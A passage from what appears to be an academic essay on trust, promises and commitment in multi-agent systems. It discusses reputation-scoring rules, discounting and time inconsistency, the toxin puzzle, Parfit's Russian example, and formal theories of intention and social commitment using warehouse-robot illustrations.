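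The formula assumes that the helper has a fixed chance of keeping each promise, so an old success counts as much as a recent failure. Suppose this helper permanently loses its motivation and breaks every promise from now on. After $f$ failures in a row, its score is $20/(22+f)$, which is 0.5 after 18 failures. If the initiator's minimum were 0.5, it would consider this helper acceptable until the 19th broken promise in a row.

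A forgetting factor makes the score respond faster. With a factor of 0.8, the initiator multiplies its totals of kept and broken promises by 0.8 before adding each new result. A promise from five dealings ago then has about a third of the weight of the latest one. After a long run of kept promises, the total weight levels off at 5, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. Four broken promises in a row then lower it to 0.71, 0.60, 0.51 and finally 0.44, which is below one half.

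Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. If a helper keeps 80% of its promises, a score that weights all dealings equally has a standard deviation of about 0.04 after 100 dealings, and this keeps shrinking as dealings accumulate. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the standard deviation stays at about 0.10 however long the two agents work together. That factor also caps the score at 0.86, so an initiator that requires at least 0.9 would reject every helper.

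Bad records also fade sooner under the forgetting rule. A helper with a long history of broken promises has a score of 0.14, and four kept promises raise it above one half. Without forgetting, a helper that had kept one promise in 20 would need to keep 19 in a row to pass one half.

Another approach is to model the change directly. Ehab ElSalamouny, Vladimiro Sassone and Mogens Nielsen proposed a trust model based on hidden Markov models, in which an agent switches between states that others can't see and behaves differently in each. Suppose a helper keeps 95% of its promises when it is willing and 20% when it is unwilling, and has a 5% chance of switching states each day. If the initiator deals with the helper once a day, then after a long run of kept promises it puts the chance of another at 0.90. It reacts to a failure much faster than under either counting rule, because its model allows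 for the possibility that the helper has switched.

| Broken promises in a row | All dealings count equally (19 of 20 kept) | Forgetting factor of 0.8 | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The switching model is also useful for deciding when to ask, because its forecast depends on when the promise is due. After the same long run of kept promises, the chance that the helper keeps the next one is 0.90 if it is due tomorrow, 0.79 if it is due in five days, and 0.62 if it is due in 20 days. The counting rules give the same number for all three dates.

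But somebody has to supply the switching rate and the helper's reliability in each state, or estimate them from a long record. If the helper never switches but fails by accident one time in ten, the initiator will sometimes see two failures in a row and wrongly conclude that the helper has become unwilling.

### Agents that build trust in order to exploit it

In the cases so far, the helper's behaviour has changed for reasons unrelated to its score, but a strategic helper may take the score into account. It can keep many promises that take little effort and then break one with a lot at stake. In a simple count, 19 kept promises to carry small boxes outweigh one broken promise to guard the whole warehouse.

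Smith and desJardins studied agents of this kind in *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). They define competence as the probability that an agent succeeds in doing what it intends. Integrity is the agent's commitment to maintaining its reputation, which they represent by the agent's estimate of the probability that the game will continue for another round. An agent that expects many more rounds has more to lose by cheating.

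The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get 3 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In each round, a random multiplier scaled these payoffs. It averaged 1 and was usually small but occasionally very large. An agent could therefore run a confidence trick by cooperating when the stakes were low and defecting when they were high.

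Smith and desJardins's trust-based agents assume that a partner they cheat will never cooperate again. By a rough calculation, cheating then gains an agent 2 points times the current multiplier and loses it about 2 points in each later round. If the chance of another round is always 0.8, an agent can expect four more, so cheating gains more than it loses when the multiplier is above 4, which happens in about 2% of rounds. An agent that cheated only in those rounds would cooperate 98% of the time and have a nearly perfect trust score, but it would cheat its partner when the most was at stake. If the chance of another round is 0.9, the multiplier has to exceed 9, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds.

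The experiments are consistent with this. Smith and desJardins put 50 agents of each of six types into an evolving population and ran it for 1,000 generations. When agents never made mistakes and the chance of another round was 0.9, unconditional defectors quickly died out and no other strategy had an advantage. At 0.8, agents that considered how long they expected the game to last eliminated all the others. But when agents also failed to carry out their intentions 20% of the time, tit-for-tat won easily. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it can forgive a failure. The trust-based agents did worse because they wrongly assumed that no partner would forgive them.

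The agents in these experiments received correct estimates of competence and integrity, so the results show how much such estimates help an agent that already has them. In *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, Smith and desJardins (2009) had agents learn during play by testing competing hypotheses about their partner, and they report that this worked well against a variety of opponents. A related thesis proposal, described in UMBC ebiquity's *A Model For Trust And Reputation*, adds forgiveness and forgetfulness as separate components of trust.

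In *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, Hazard and Singh go further and identify trustworthiness with patience, which they measure by a discount factor, $\gamma$. Someone who values $100 tomorrow the same as $90 today has a daily discount factor of 0.9. Keeping a promise usually means giving up something now for a later benefit, such as repeat business. If an agent must give up $c$ now to get a benefit $b$ after $t$ days, and is self-interested, it keeps the promise when $\gamma^t b > c$. Suppose it must give up 10 now to get 12 in five days. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 values the benefit at 10.8 and keeps the promise, while one with a factor of 0.95 values it at 9.3 and doesn't.

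Hazard and Singh prove that, under their assumptions, any single number that measures trustworthiness must be equivalent to a discount factor. They assume that the number can be used to compare agents, and that a more trustworthy agent will give up more to keep a commitment. They also assume that an agent indifferent between two sets of events remains indifferent when both are moved by the same amount of time. A factor of $\gamma^t$ has this property because moving everything by a week multiplies all the values by the same amount.

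This measure has the advantage of taking the stakes into account. Hazard and Singh criticise several earlier systems because a good record of delivering single items would count just as much when judging an order for a million. They also object to systems that only require a score to stay above a threshold, since a strategic agent can cheat as often as the threshold allows. The same objection applies to Griffiths's minimum trust value. A buyer who has an estimate of a seller's patience can instead work out when the seller would gain from cheating.

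In their market example, a seller can pass off a poor item as a good one, but every buyer who hears about it will stop buying from that seller. If the seller's discount factor is 0.5 and only one buyer would find out, cheating pays when it brings in more than twice the profit of an honest sale. If ten buyers would find out, it has to bring in more than eleven times that profit. So a seller that has treated customers well when they talk to one another may still cheat a customer who talks to nobody.

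The stability assumption is the weak point for commitments made well in advance. Hazard and Singh give the example of a nearly bankrupt business that sells goods without checking their quality properly. They allow for this by letting trustworthiness vary with context, and require only that it changes slowly compared with the rate of dealings. But if a buyer orders goods for delivery in six months, the context may change before they arrive. Stability also rules out preference reversal, where an agent that plans to keep a promise changes its mind merely because the burden of keeping it is now close. An agent that fits the theorem can still break a promise because its circumstances have changed or because it never intended to keep it.

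### Distrust and not relying on someone

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argues in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that trust and distrust are attitudes to commitments. We trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate when there is no commitment.

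An agent can therefore rely on another without trusting it. Suppose agent 3 recharges every morning, and agent 1 has come to expect it in the delivery area at that time. If agent 3 changes its routine, this may disrupt agent 1's plans, but agent 3 hasn't let agent 1 down, because it never committed to being there. Not relying on an agent doesn't imply distrust, either. Agent 1 doesn't rely on agent 2 to lift a large box alone, because agent 2 can't do that and has never offered to.

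Griffiths calls an agent distrusted when its trust value is below the minimum, whether or not the agent has promised anything. On Hawley's account, agent 1 can't yet distrust agent 3 to store a box if agent 3 hasn't committed to storing it. Agent 1 only predicts that agent 3 would break such a commitment. Agent 1 would distrust agent 3 if it accepted agent 3's promise and then quietly arranged for someone else to do the job.

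The difference matters because Griffiths's conventions let a helper that has lost its motivation withdraw if it gives notice. A helper that does this nine times out of ten has honoured every commitment in the form it was given, so an initiator has no reason to distrust it but would be foolish to build a plan around it. Another helper might turn up nine times out of ten and disappear without notice on the tenth, which makes it more likely to do the work even though it has broken a commitment. An initiator deciding whether to depend on a helper needs to know how likely the work is to get done, but it has to exclude permitted withdrawals when judging whether the helper honours its commitments. Griffiths's single score is closer to a measure of whether the work gets done, even though he uses it as evidence about reneging.

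Burgess is less interested in who is at fault, which he regards as a separate, human judgement. His Promise Theory treats every system as a set of agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. On this view, an agent that relies on a promise takes on the risk that it won't be kept, and should have planned for that and found alternative suppliers. This is reasonable advice for the initiator's planning, but it gives no estimate of how large the risk is.

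### Whether a ranking is enough

Griffiths could reply that an initiator doesn't need an accurate probability. It has to ask somebody, and a rough score is better than picking a helper at random. If busy days and long delays make every helper less reliable by about the same proportion, the most trusted one will still be the best choice. The score is also easy to maintain, which was the reason for using a single number.

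This is a good defence of the score for choosing between helpers when a job starts now, but a weaker one for commitments made in advance, because helpers may differ in how quickly they lose interest. Suppose one helper honours 95% of fresh promises but its motivation lapses at a rate of 0.08 a day, while another honours 80% and lapses at 0.02 a day. The first helper is the better choice for jobs due within about three days. For a job due in ten days, the first helper has a 43% chance of delivering and the second has a 65% chance, so an initiator that had ranked them on last-minute requests would choose the wrong one for that job.

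The other decisions in Griffiths's model also need more than a ranking, because they depend on the size of the numbers. The initiator compares trust with a minimum, adds up risks to choose a plan, and compares the resulting rating with a threshold to decide when to ask. Griffiths expects trust values to become usefully accurate as agents gain experience of one another, but he set the warehouse agents' starting values by hand, so the worked example doesn't show that this happens.

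## How motivations change between promise and performance

The illustrations so far gave each helper a single lapse rate without considering why its motivation lapses. A helper that promised sincerely can stop wanting to help for four reasons. Its circumstances may change so that helping no longer serves its motivations. A better opportunity may turn up. The helper may come to prefer breaking the promise simply because time has passed. Or it may already have received its benefit and have only the burden of helping left. An initiator that knew enough about the helper could predict the last two on the day it asked for help.

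### Changed circumstances and better opportunities

A helper in Griffiths's model agrees to a request if the value of the goal outweighs the burden of the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when agent 4 promises to help, storing the large box is worth 4 to it and the burden of lifting one end is 1. Before the lift, agent 4 stores two small boxes. Each success weakens its motivation to tidy, so storing the large box is now worth only 0.5 to it. The burden is still 1, so agent 4 would refuse if agent 1 asked now.

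Suppose instead that storing the box is still worth 4, but agent 4's power has run low and recharging is worth 6. If neither job has a fixed time, the two intentions don't conflict, and agent 4 keeps both. Griffiths's agents act on whichever intention is most valuable at the moment, so agent 4 goes to the charging point instead of storing the box.

Agent 1 may get no warning that agent 4 is no longer willing to help, because the convention about withdrawing applies when a goal has lost its value to a participant, and this goal hasn't. But agent 4 will probably be willing again once it has recharged, so a better opportunity may only delay its help.

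The chance of better opportunities also gives helpers a reason not to bind themselves. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what they will be able to get. They will therefore give something up to keep their options open.

### When the passage of time reverses a choice

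Strotz found that someone who chooses the best plan today generally won't follow it later if they are free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as they expected. The plan they first judged best is no longer the one they judge best at the later date, which economists call time inconsistency.

People's motivations change between promise and performance because of how they discount future benefits. Strotz used the example of drinking champagne on September 26. He might value it highly because that is his birthday, and this reason stays the same as the day approaches. But if he values it less because it is far away, its value to him will rise as it gets closer. Only discounting by distance in time can make him change his mind about a plan.

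Suppose a helper divides the value of any benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives. This is the discount formula $1/(1 + a \times \text{delay})$ from MIT OpenCourseWare economics notes, with $a = 1$. The helper gets 100 on day 12 if it keeps its promise, or 60 on day 10 if it breaks the promise and takes another job.

| Day of judgement | Keeping the promise (100 on day 12) | Breaking it (60 on day 10) |
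|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

On day 0, the helper prefers to keep the promise, so it promises sincerely. On day 10, it prefers the other job and breaks the promise. Both jobs and both rewards are what it expected, but its preference has changed because the two extra days of waiting raise the divisor from 1 to 3 on day 10, compared with 11 to 13 on day 0.

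This can't happen to a helper that discounts at a constant rate. Suppose its daily discount factor, the measure of patience that Hazard and Singh use, is $\gamma$. On day $s$, the value of keeping the promise divided by the value of breaking it is

$$\frac{100\,\gamma^{12-s}}{60\,\gamma^{10-s}} = \frac{100}{60}\,\gamma^2 .$$

The comparison doesn't depend on $s$, the day of judgement, so the helper ranks the two options the same way every day. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 28.2 on day 0 and the other job 20.9; on day 10 the values are 81 and 60. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, the helper prefers the other job from the start, so it can't sincerely make the promise. A constant rate of impatience can therefore lead a helper to refuse or lie, but not to change which option it prefers.

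Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate guarantees, for plans in general, that people will later choose what they planned. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

Other discount functions don't reverse every choice. With the formula in the table, the helper makes the promise on day 0 and breaks it on day 10 only if the other job is worth between 33.3 and 84.6. The helper doesn't make the promise if the job is worth more than that, and keeps it if the job is worth less.

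The shape of the discounting also affects how much warning the initiator could get. The helper in the table already prefers the other job on day 9. The MIT notes describe another form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which combines a constant daily rate with a fixed proportional cut to the value of everything that isn't immediate. If that cut is a half and the daily factor is 0.98, keeping the promise is worth 47.1 on day 9 and the other job is worth 29.4. On day 10, keeping the promise is worth 48.0 and the other job is worth 60. An initiator that checked on day 9 would get a sincere assurance that the helper was still coming.

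Waiting until day 10 to ask wouldn't get the initiator any help either. The helper would refuse, and by then the initiator might have done its own share of the work. But the initiator would at least avoid relying on a promise the helper was going to break.

The promise in this example is sincere only because the helper doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. Strotz thought someone who foresaw this would either arrange things so that they had to follow the plan, which he called precommitment, or reject any plan they wouldn't follow. A helper that rejected such plans would turn the request down on day 0.

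Strotz supposed that most people start life discounting the future inconsistently and learn to plan consistently. He relied on everyday observations. The US Army, for example, attracted volunteers by letting them begin their service with a period of leave, and Strotz himself chose to have his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. Griffiths's agents, as he specified them, can't discount inconsistently, because the value of a goal depends on the current strength of their motivations and not on how far away the benefit is.

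### Benefits that arrive before the cost

Suppose agent 1 helps agent 4 store a box on Monday, and agent 4 promises to return the favour on Tuesday. By Tuesday, agent 4's own box is in the store and its drive for tidiness has fallen, so it may gain nothing from the effort of lifting agent 1's box. Receiving help can therefore remove an agent's reason to help in return. Two agents that both want the same box stored avoid this problem, because neither benefits until both have done the work.

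Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that if two parties agree to act at different times and no authority can enforce the agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. He thought words alone were too weak to restrain people's ambition, greed and anger. But he also argued that a party whose partner has already performed has good reason to do its part, because nobody known to break agreements can count on finding allies. That reason is weak for a helper that expects no further dealings, like the agents in Smith and desJardins's experiments that thought the game would soon end.

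Economists study a related danger, the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth little without the other's cooperation, and the other uses this to demand better terms. Suppose agent 1's plan is worth 100 when finished, agent 1 must first do 30 units of work, and agent 4 has agreed to help for a payment of 20. Agent 1 expects to gain 50. Once agent 1 has done its work, agent 4 demands 80. Agent 1 now loses 10 if it pays and 30 if it refuses, unless it can find someone else to help. So it pays, though it would not have started if it had foreseen the demand.

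In this case, agent 4 hasn't received anything yet. Its motivation to help may be as strong as before, but its bargaining position has improved. The hold-up problem is also a reason not to wait to ask, because an initiator that uses the delayed strategy does its own work before it has agreed any terms. An early agreement protects the initiator if the helper would find it hard to reopen the terms. Griffiths's model doesn't include this disadvantage of waiting, because his helpers can only accept or decline and he leaves negotiation to other research.

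### Whether a helper can intend to do what it will have no reason to do

A helper with any foresight would know, when it promised, that it would benefit before it had to help. A case in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows why this makes a sincere promise difficult. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning. The person is then free to change their mind.

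In the toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. Most people would accept a day's illness for that much money. But by the afternoon, they will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. Someone who understands this at midnight expects not to drink it, and so doesn't intend to. Planning to change one's mind later doesn't help, because a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink the toxin either.

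Kavka concluded that people can't adopt an intention merely because having it would benefit them. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, just as a belief rests on evidence. He ruled out arrangements that would give people a reason to drink, such as signing a contract to give all their money to a political party they hate if they don't drink, or promising to drink when the other person wouldn't release them from the promise.

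That last exclusion matters for helpers because a promise to another agent can supply the missing reason, but only if the helper cares about keeping its word. The agents in Griffiths's thesis have no such motivation. If one of them takes its benefit in advance and foresees that it will then have no reason to help, it can refuse or lie, but it can't promise sincerely. Sincere promises that fail for this reason must therefore come from helpers that didn't look ahead or that wrongly expected to have some other reason to help.

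The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka. As Levy (2009) explains in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it brings a million dollars and a day of pain, while doing neither brings nothing. The first course is better, so it is rational to adopt it and then, if the afternoon turns out as expected, to drink.

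The obvious objection is that taking the money and pouring the toxin away would be better still. In Levy's reconstruction, Gauthier can reply that nobody can plan to do this, because intending to drink the toxin requires believing that one will. Levy isn't persuaded. He thinks it could be rational to form an intention to do something irrational, without that making the act rational. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) also criticises Gauthier's reply and a similar one by Edward McClennen.

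Levy's objection is convincing if we consider the afternoon alone, since the person gains nothing by drinking. But if a helper reasoned as Gauthier recommends, other agents could safely help it first, and it would benefit from exchanges that a helper who reasoned differently would miss. An initiator would still have difficulty telling such a helper from one that merely claims to reason this way.

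Gauthier's principle applies only when circumstances are as the agent anticipated. A helper that followed it would keep a promise when the only change was that time had passed or the benefit had already arrived, since it could have anticipated both. It could still withdraw if circumstances changed unexpectedly or an unforeseen opportunity arose.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. On day 10, the helper in the earlier example may believe that taking the other job is best, so telling it to do what it thinks best will not help. Holton approaches this problem through resolutions, which Carl Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes as a special sort of intention. A resolution pairs the intention to act with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first.

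Philosophy lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare defend this kind of firmness on the grounds that someone who never reconsiders a resolution isn't being irrational, even if reconsidering would have changed their mind. They are being irrational if they do reconsider, decide that it would be rational to change the resolution, and then don't. In the example, the helper should turn up on day 10 without comparing the two jobs again.

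*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. A helper that wants the other job enough to abandon its promise may also want it enough to abandon its intention not to reconsider. A helper that refuses to reconsider will also miss changes that should affect its decision, such as the box already being gone. The strategy doesn't help much with the toxin either. A resolution protects a decision from later temptation, but the person in Kavka's story can already see at midnight that there will be no reason to drink.

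### Binding a later self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who foresees that his motivations may change and tries to prevent this from affecting what he does. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

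Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when a person's judgement is impaired, as when someone who made a friend promise not to give them cigarettes later begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife can believe her husband is unable to release her only if she believes that she made the promise to someone else, his earlier self.

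This view holds the wife to her promise, but it would make many promises by helpers less secure. Parfit thinks it plausible that an obligation weakens as the promiser becomes less closely connected psychologically to their earlier self. Someone can promise to help another person and all that person's later selves, but it is less clear that they can commit their own later selves to help.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the example fails because, if one self can't bind another, the young man can't give away land his later self will inherit. Beck adds that about twenty years have probably changed the wife as well, in which case the promise no longer binds her. If Parfit says the young man can bind the older one after all, he is using a different concept of promising.

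Beck's objection seriously weakens the account of successive selves, but the Russian's precaution doesn't depend on that account. The document will take effect whoever he has become, as long as his wife withholds her consent to revoking it. The outcome now depends on her reliability instead of his future motivation, and her motivation could fail in any of the ways his could.

The Russian changes his mind because what he cares about has changed, which doesn't fit neatly among the four sources of motivational change. He inherits the estates as expected, and no new opportunity has come up. Griffiths's agents can't lose their ideals altogether, because their set of motivations is fixed. In his later paper on clans, Griffiths allows the set of active motivations to change over the long term, but expects it to stay fairly stable over the medium term. An initiator can probably ignore this kind of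 change when it needs help in two weeks, but not when it needs help in 20 years.

It isn't obvious that the earlier motivation should take priority. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different individuals, and saw no simple way to decide whose wishes should count. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Aditi Bagchi regards fickleness, the continual revision of one's values and plans, as morally valuable. Long-term obligations hold people to their older values at the expense of the revised ones. A helper that reneges may therefore have improved its judgement, though the initiator still loses the promised help.

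### Belief change as a sign of motivational change

Griffiths's initiator estimates how fast other agents' motivations are changing by counting changes in its own beliefs. This works if the events that change its beliefs also change the helper's beliefs, and if those changes affect the helper's motivations. Both conditions are plausible in the warehouse, where a rush of deliveries would change many of agent 1's beliefs and probably affect agent 4's motivation for tidiness too.

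Even in such favourable conditions, the count measures only how many chances the helper's motivation has had to change. Suppose agent 1 observes five belief changes per reasoning cycle and will need help 20 cycles from now, so it expects 100 changes. If each change independently has a 0.2% chance of ending agent 4's willingness, agent 4 has an 82% chance of still being willing at the end. With the same count but a 2% chance per change, that falls to 13%.

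The initiator could estimate from experience the chance of losing the helper's willingness with each belief change. For example, if it had relied on 40 similar promises, each over about 100 belief changes, and the helper had stayed willing in 33 of them, that chance would be about 0.2%. Griffiths's rule doesn't include this estimate, so a designer has to guess how much belief change is too much.

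The count also fails when the helper responds to things the initiator can't observe. Agent 4's power may run low while agent 1 sees no change. Or the two may be in different rooms, with deliveries arriving in one while nothing happens in the other.

A reversal caused by the passage of time is even harder to detect by counting belief changes. The helper in the earlier example changed its preference on day 8 although nothing else had to change, so an initiator using this count would have considered an early request safe. It would have done better to ask when the helper's rewards were due. A helper that has just received its benefit may also lose its motivation through one event, which adds almost nothing to the count. The measure is useful mainly for changes in shared circumstances and opportunities that both agents can see.

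It can also give false alarms. Agent 4 wants to store the large box because it can see the box waiting. As long as the box stays in view, the sight of it may keep agent 4's tidiness high, even if much else in the warehouse changes.

In the clans paper, Griffiths has agents look for a more specific sign. When an agent often fails to find suitable helpers, it reassesses similar requests that it declined in the past. If they would be valuable enough to it now, it concludes that agents may be missing chances to cooperate because their motivations are strong at different times. The agent is using its own motivations as evidence about everyone else's, which Griffiths had avoided in the thesis. But whether a request has become worth accepting is much closer to what an initiator needs to know than how many beliefs have changed.

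### Unwilling agents that become willing

The model used earlier to compare asking early with asking late assumed that a lapsed motivation never returns. That assumption fits the Russian's ideals better than a warehouse agent's need to recharge. If a helper can instead switch in either direction, with the same 5% daily chance as in the switching model of trust, a helper that is willing today has a 67% chance of being willing in ten days and a 56% chance in 20. If it could never become willing again after a lapse, the chances would be 60% and 36%. Fluctuating motivations therefore threaten early commitments less than permanent lapses do, especially when the delay is long.

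By the same arithmetic, a helper that refuses today has a 33% chance of being willing in ten days. If three helpers refuse and their motivations change independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will be willing by then. An initiator that has received only refusals shouldn't abandon its plan immediately if it can wait and ask again.

Under Griffiths's conventions, a helper that loses its motivation during the delay withdraws, even if it would have been willing again by the time the initiator needed it. With the switching rate above, about 8% of initially willing helpers are lost this way when the delay is 10 days, and about 20% when it is 20 days.

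## Dropped intentions and broken commitments

A helper that loses its motivation will often drop its intention to help. This lets nobody down if the helper never told anyone about the intention. But if agent 4 had promised agent 1 that it would lift one end of the large box, agent 1 is now relying on help that agent 4 no longer intends to give.

This difference can be easy to miss because people use "commitment" both for keeping a promise and for sticking to a goal. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) notes that philosophers of action often connect the word with intention, while ethicists mainly connect it with endorsing a norm.

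### What a helper intends and what it owes

Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, treats a social commitment as a relation in which one agent, the debtor, owes something to another, the creditor. For the promised lift, agent 4 is the debtor and agent 1 is the creditor. The relation belongs to a wider setting that supports it, as when eBay penalises a seller who doesn't ship the goods. An intention, which Singh calls a psychological commitment, involves only the agent that has it.

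Social commitments are usually conditional. Suppose Bianca offers to supply Alessia with a camera if Alessia pays for it. Once Alessia pays, Bianca owes her the camera. Bianca discharges the commitment by supplying it, and if she never does, she has violated the commitment. Singh argues that the commitment doesn't depend on what either of them believes. Even if Bianca made the offer only to stop Alessia from buying elsewhere, and Alessia guessed this, Bianca is still committed and Alessia can still complain.

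A debtor can cancel a commitment or delegate it to another agent, and a creditor can release the debtor. An agent that stops wanting to lift a box has done none of these things, so its commitment stands. When Singh tests whether an agent has complied with an agreed procedure, he counts even a cancellation against the debtor, just as he does a violation.

An agent can also be committed to something it doesn't intend to do. Singh describes an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of seating them all. If each passenger independently has an 80% chance of turning up (an invented figure), more than 100 will arrive for about 15% of flights. The airline will still turn away fewer than one in 200 of those who arrive, so its record will look excellent. Singh doesn't consider this deception, since the airline may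 sincerely expect to have a seat for everyone who comes.

### Which failures should lower trust

Suppose agent 4 has promised to lift the box at noon and doesn't appear. What agent 1 should conclude depends on the reason.

| What happened | Agent 4's intention | Agent 4's commitment | What agent 1 should trust less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lifting arm broke | It dropped the intention as impossible | Unmet | Its ability, until the arm works again |
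| It stopped caring about tidiness | It dropped the intention by choice | Still owed, unless the terms allowed withdrawal | Its motivation over long delays |
| It never meant to come | It never had one | Owed from the moment it agreed | Its word, on any task |
| It forgot | It lost the intention without deciding to | Still owed | Its memory |
| Agent 1 released it | It may have kept or dropped the intention | Ended | Nothing |

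Singh counts a commitment as violated when the promised result doesn't come about, so the agent with the broken arm has violated its commitment. But it hasn't reneged, since it could no longer do what it promised. Agent 1 has no reason to doubt the other agent's honesty, though it might doubt that agent's judgement if the arm had already been failing for weeks when the promise was made.

Some commitments are to act in a certain way rather than to achieve a result. Munindar Singh mentions a paramedic nurse who gives the recommended dose to a patient with apparent heart failure. The nurse has done the right thing even if the patient dies. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Satinder Singh (2015) apply a similar idea to promises that state a probability. On their account, an agent keeps such a promise if it follows a policy that would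 achieve the result with at least the promised probability.

In one of their examples, a robot can open a gate for a human by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. If the robot promises a 90% chance that the gate will be open by a deadline, it must be prepared to try twice, which gives it a 91% chance of success. It keeps its promise if it tries twice and fails both times, but breaks it if it was only going to try once, even if that attempt opens the gate.

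The human sees only whether the gate opens, so it takes several promises to tell these robots apart. Over ten promises, the chance that the gate opens seven times or fewer is about 5% for a robot that is always prepared to try twice and about 62% for one that never tries more than once.

When agent 4 has lost its motivation, it has reneged if it promised unconditionally, but it has behaved properly if the agreement included Griffiths's convention about withdrawing and it told agent 1. In both cases, agent 1 should be more reluctant to rely on it for jobs far in the future, but a prompt and honest withdrawal is no reason to doubt what agent 4 says.

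If agent 4 said it would help but never meant to, agent 1 has reason to distrust it on other tasks too, since an agent that lies about lifting may also lie about carrying. Agent 1 still has that reason if it discovers the lie but agent 4 turns up anyway, perhaps because it happened to be free, whereas a score based only on results would go up.

Forgetting is a form of reneging, because agent 4 could still have lifted the box, but it doesn't show dishonesty or a loss of motivation. Agent 1 can keep using a forgetful helper if it sends a reminder in the morning, though a reminder won't help with an agent that never meant to come.

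In the last case, agent 4 hasn't failed, because agent 1 released it. Agent 4 didn't lift the box in any of the five cases, so agent 1 can know this later only if it recorded the release.

Agent 1 can't blame agent 4 for not coming if its arm broke, but it can blame agent 4 for not giving warning. If the arm broke at ten o'clock and agent 4 kept quiet until noon, agent 1 lost two hours in which it could have asked agent 2.

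### Rules for giving up an intention

In the warehouse case, agent 1 has to work out afterwards why agent 4 stayed away. If it knew in advance when agent 4 was willing to give up an intention, it could make a prediction instead. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a formal theory of intention around such conditions. They start from a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal $p$, relative to a reason $q$, if

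- it believes that $p$ is not yet true;
- it wants $p$ to become true;
- it will go on wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ is false.

An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action deliberately, believing throughout that it was doing it. The agent can give up this goal only when it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed, unless the goal depends on a reason $q$, in which case it can also give up when $q$ no longer holds.

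How much a partner can predict therefore depends on $q$. If agent 4 intends to store the box because it cares about tidiness, the intention lasts only as long as it cares. If agent 4 intends to store the box because agent 1 wants it stored, the intention can outlast agent 4's own interest in tidiness, and agent 1 can end it by no longer wanting the help. Cohen and Levesque describe intentions of this second kind, which depend on beliefs about another agent's intentions, as a preliminary account of commitments between agents. In practice, though, agent 1 can't see which reason agent 4 has.

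*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares three rules for keeping an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent drops the intention when the intended result is no longer one of its goals.

| Rule | If agent 4 learns that someone has destroyed the box | If agent 4 stops wanting the box stored |
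|---|---|---|
| Blind | It keeps its intention | It keeps its intention |
| Single-minded | It drops its intention | It keeps its intention |
| Open-minded | It drops its intention | It drops its intention |

The first entry for the blind rule describes an agent that not only keeps its intention but could never accept that the box was gone, because in Rao and Georgeff's logic an agent can intend only what it believes is possible.

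Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intended. Such an agent can give up an intention only by believing it has succeeded, and the proof takes as an axiom that no agent holds an intention forever. A single-minded agent will reach the same belief if it keeps believing success is possible until then, and an open-minded agent will if it keeps the goal until then. If an agent's beliefs are also true, it will actually succeed.

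These guarantees are weaker than they sound. As Rao and Georgeff acknowledge, an agent can't control whether the extra conditions hold. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that lifted its end of the box a month late would satisfy the theorem. The theorem concerns one agent's intentions, so it doesn't require agent 4 to tell agent 1 anything.

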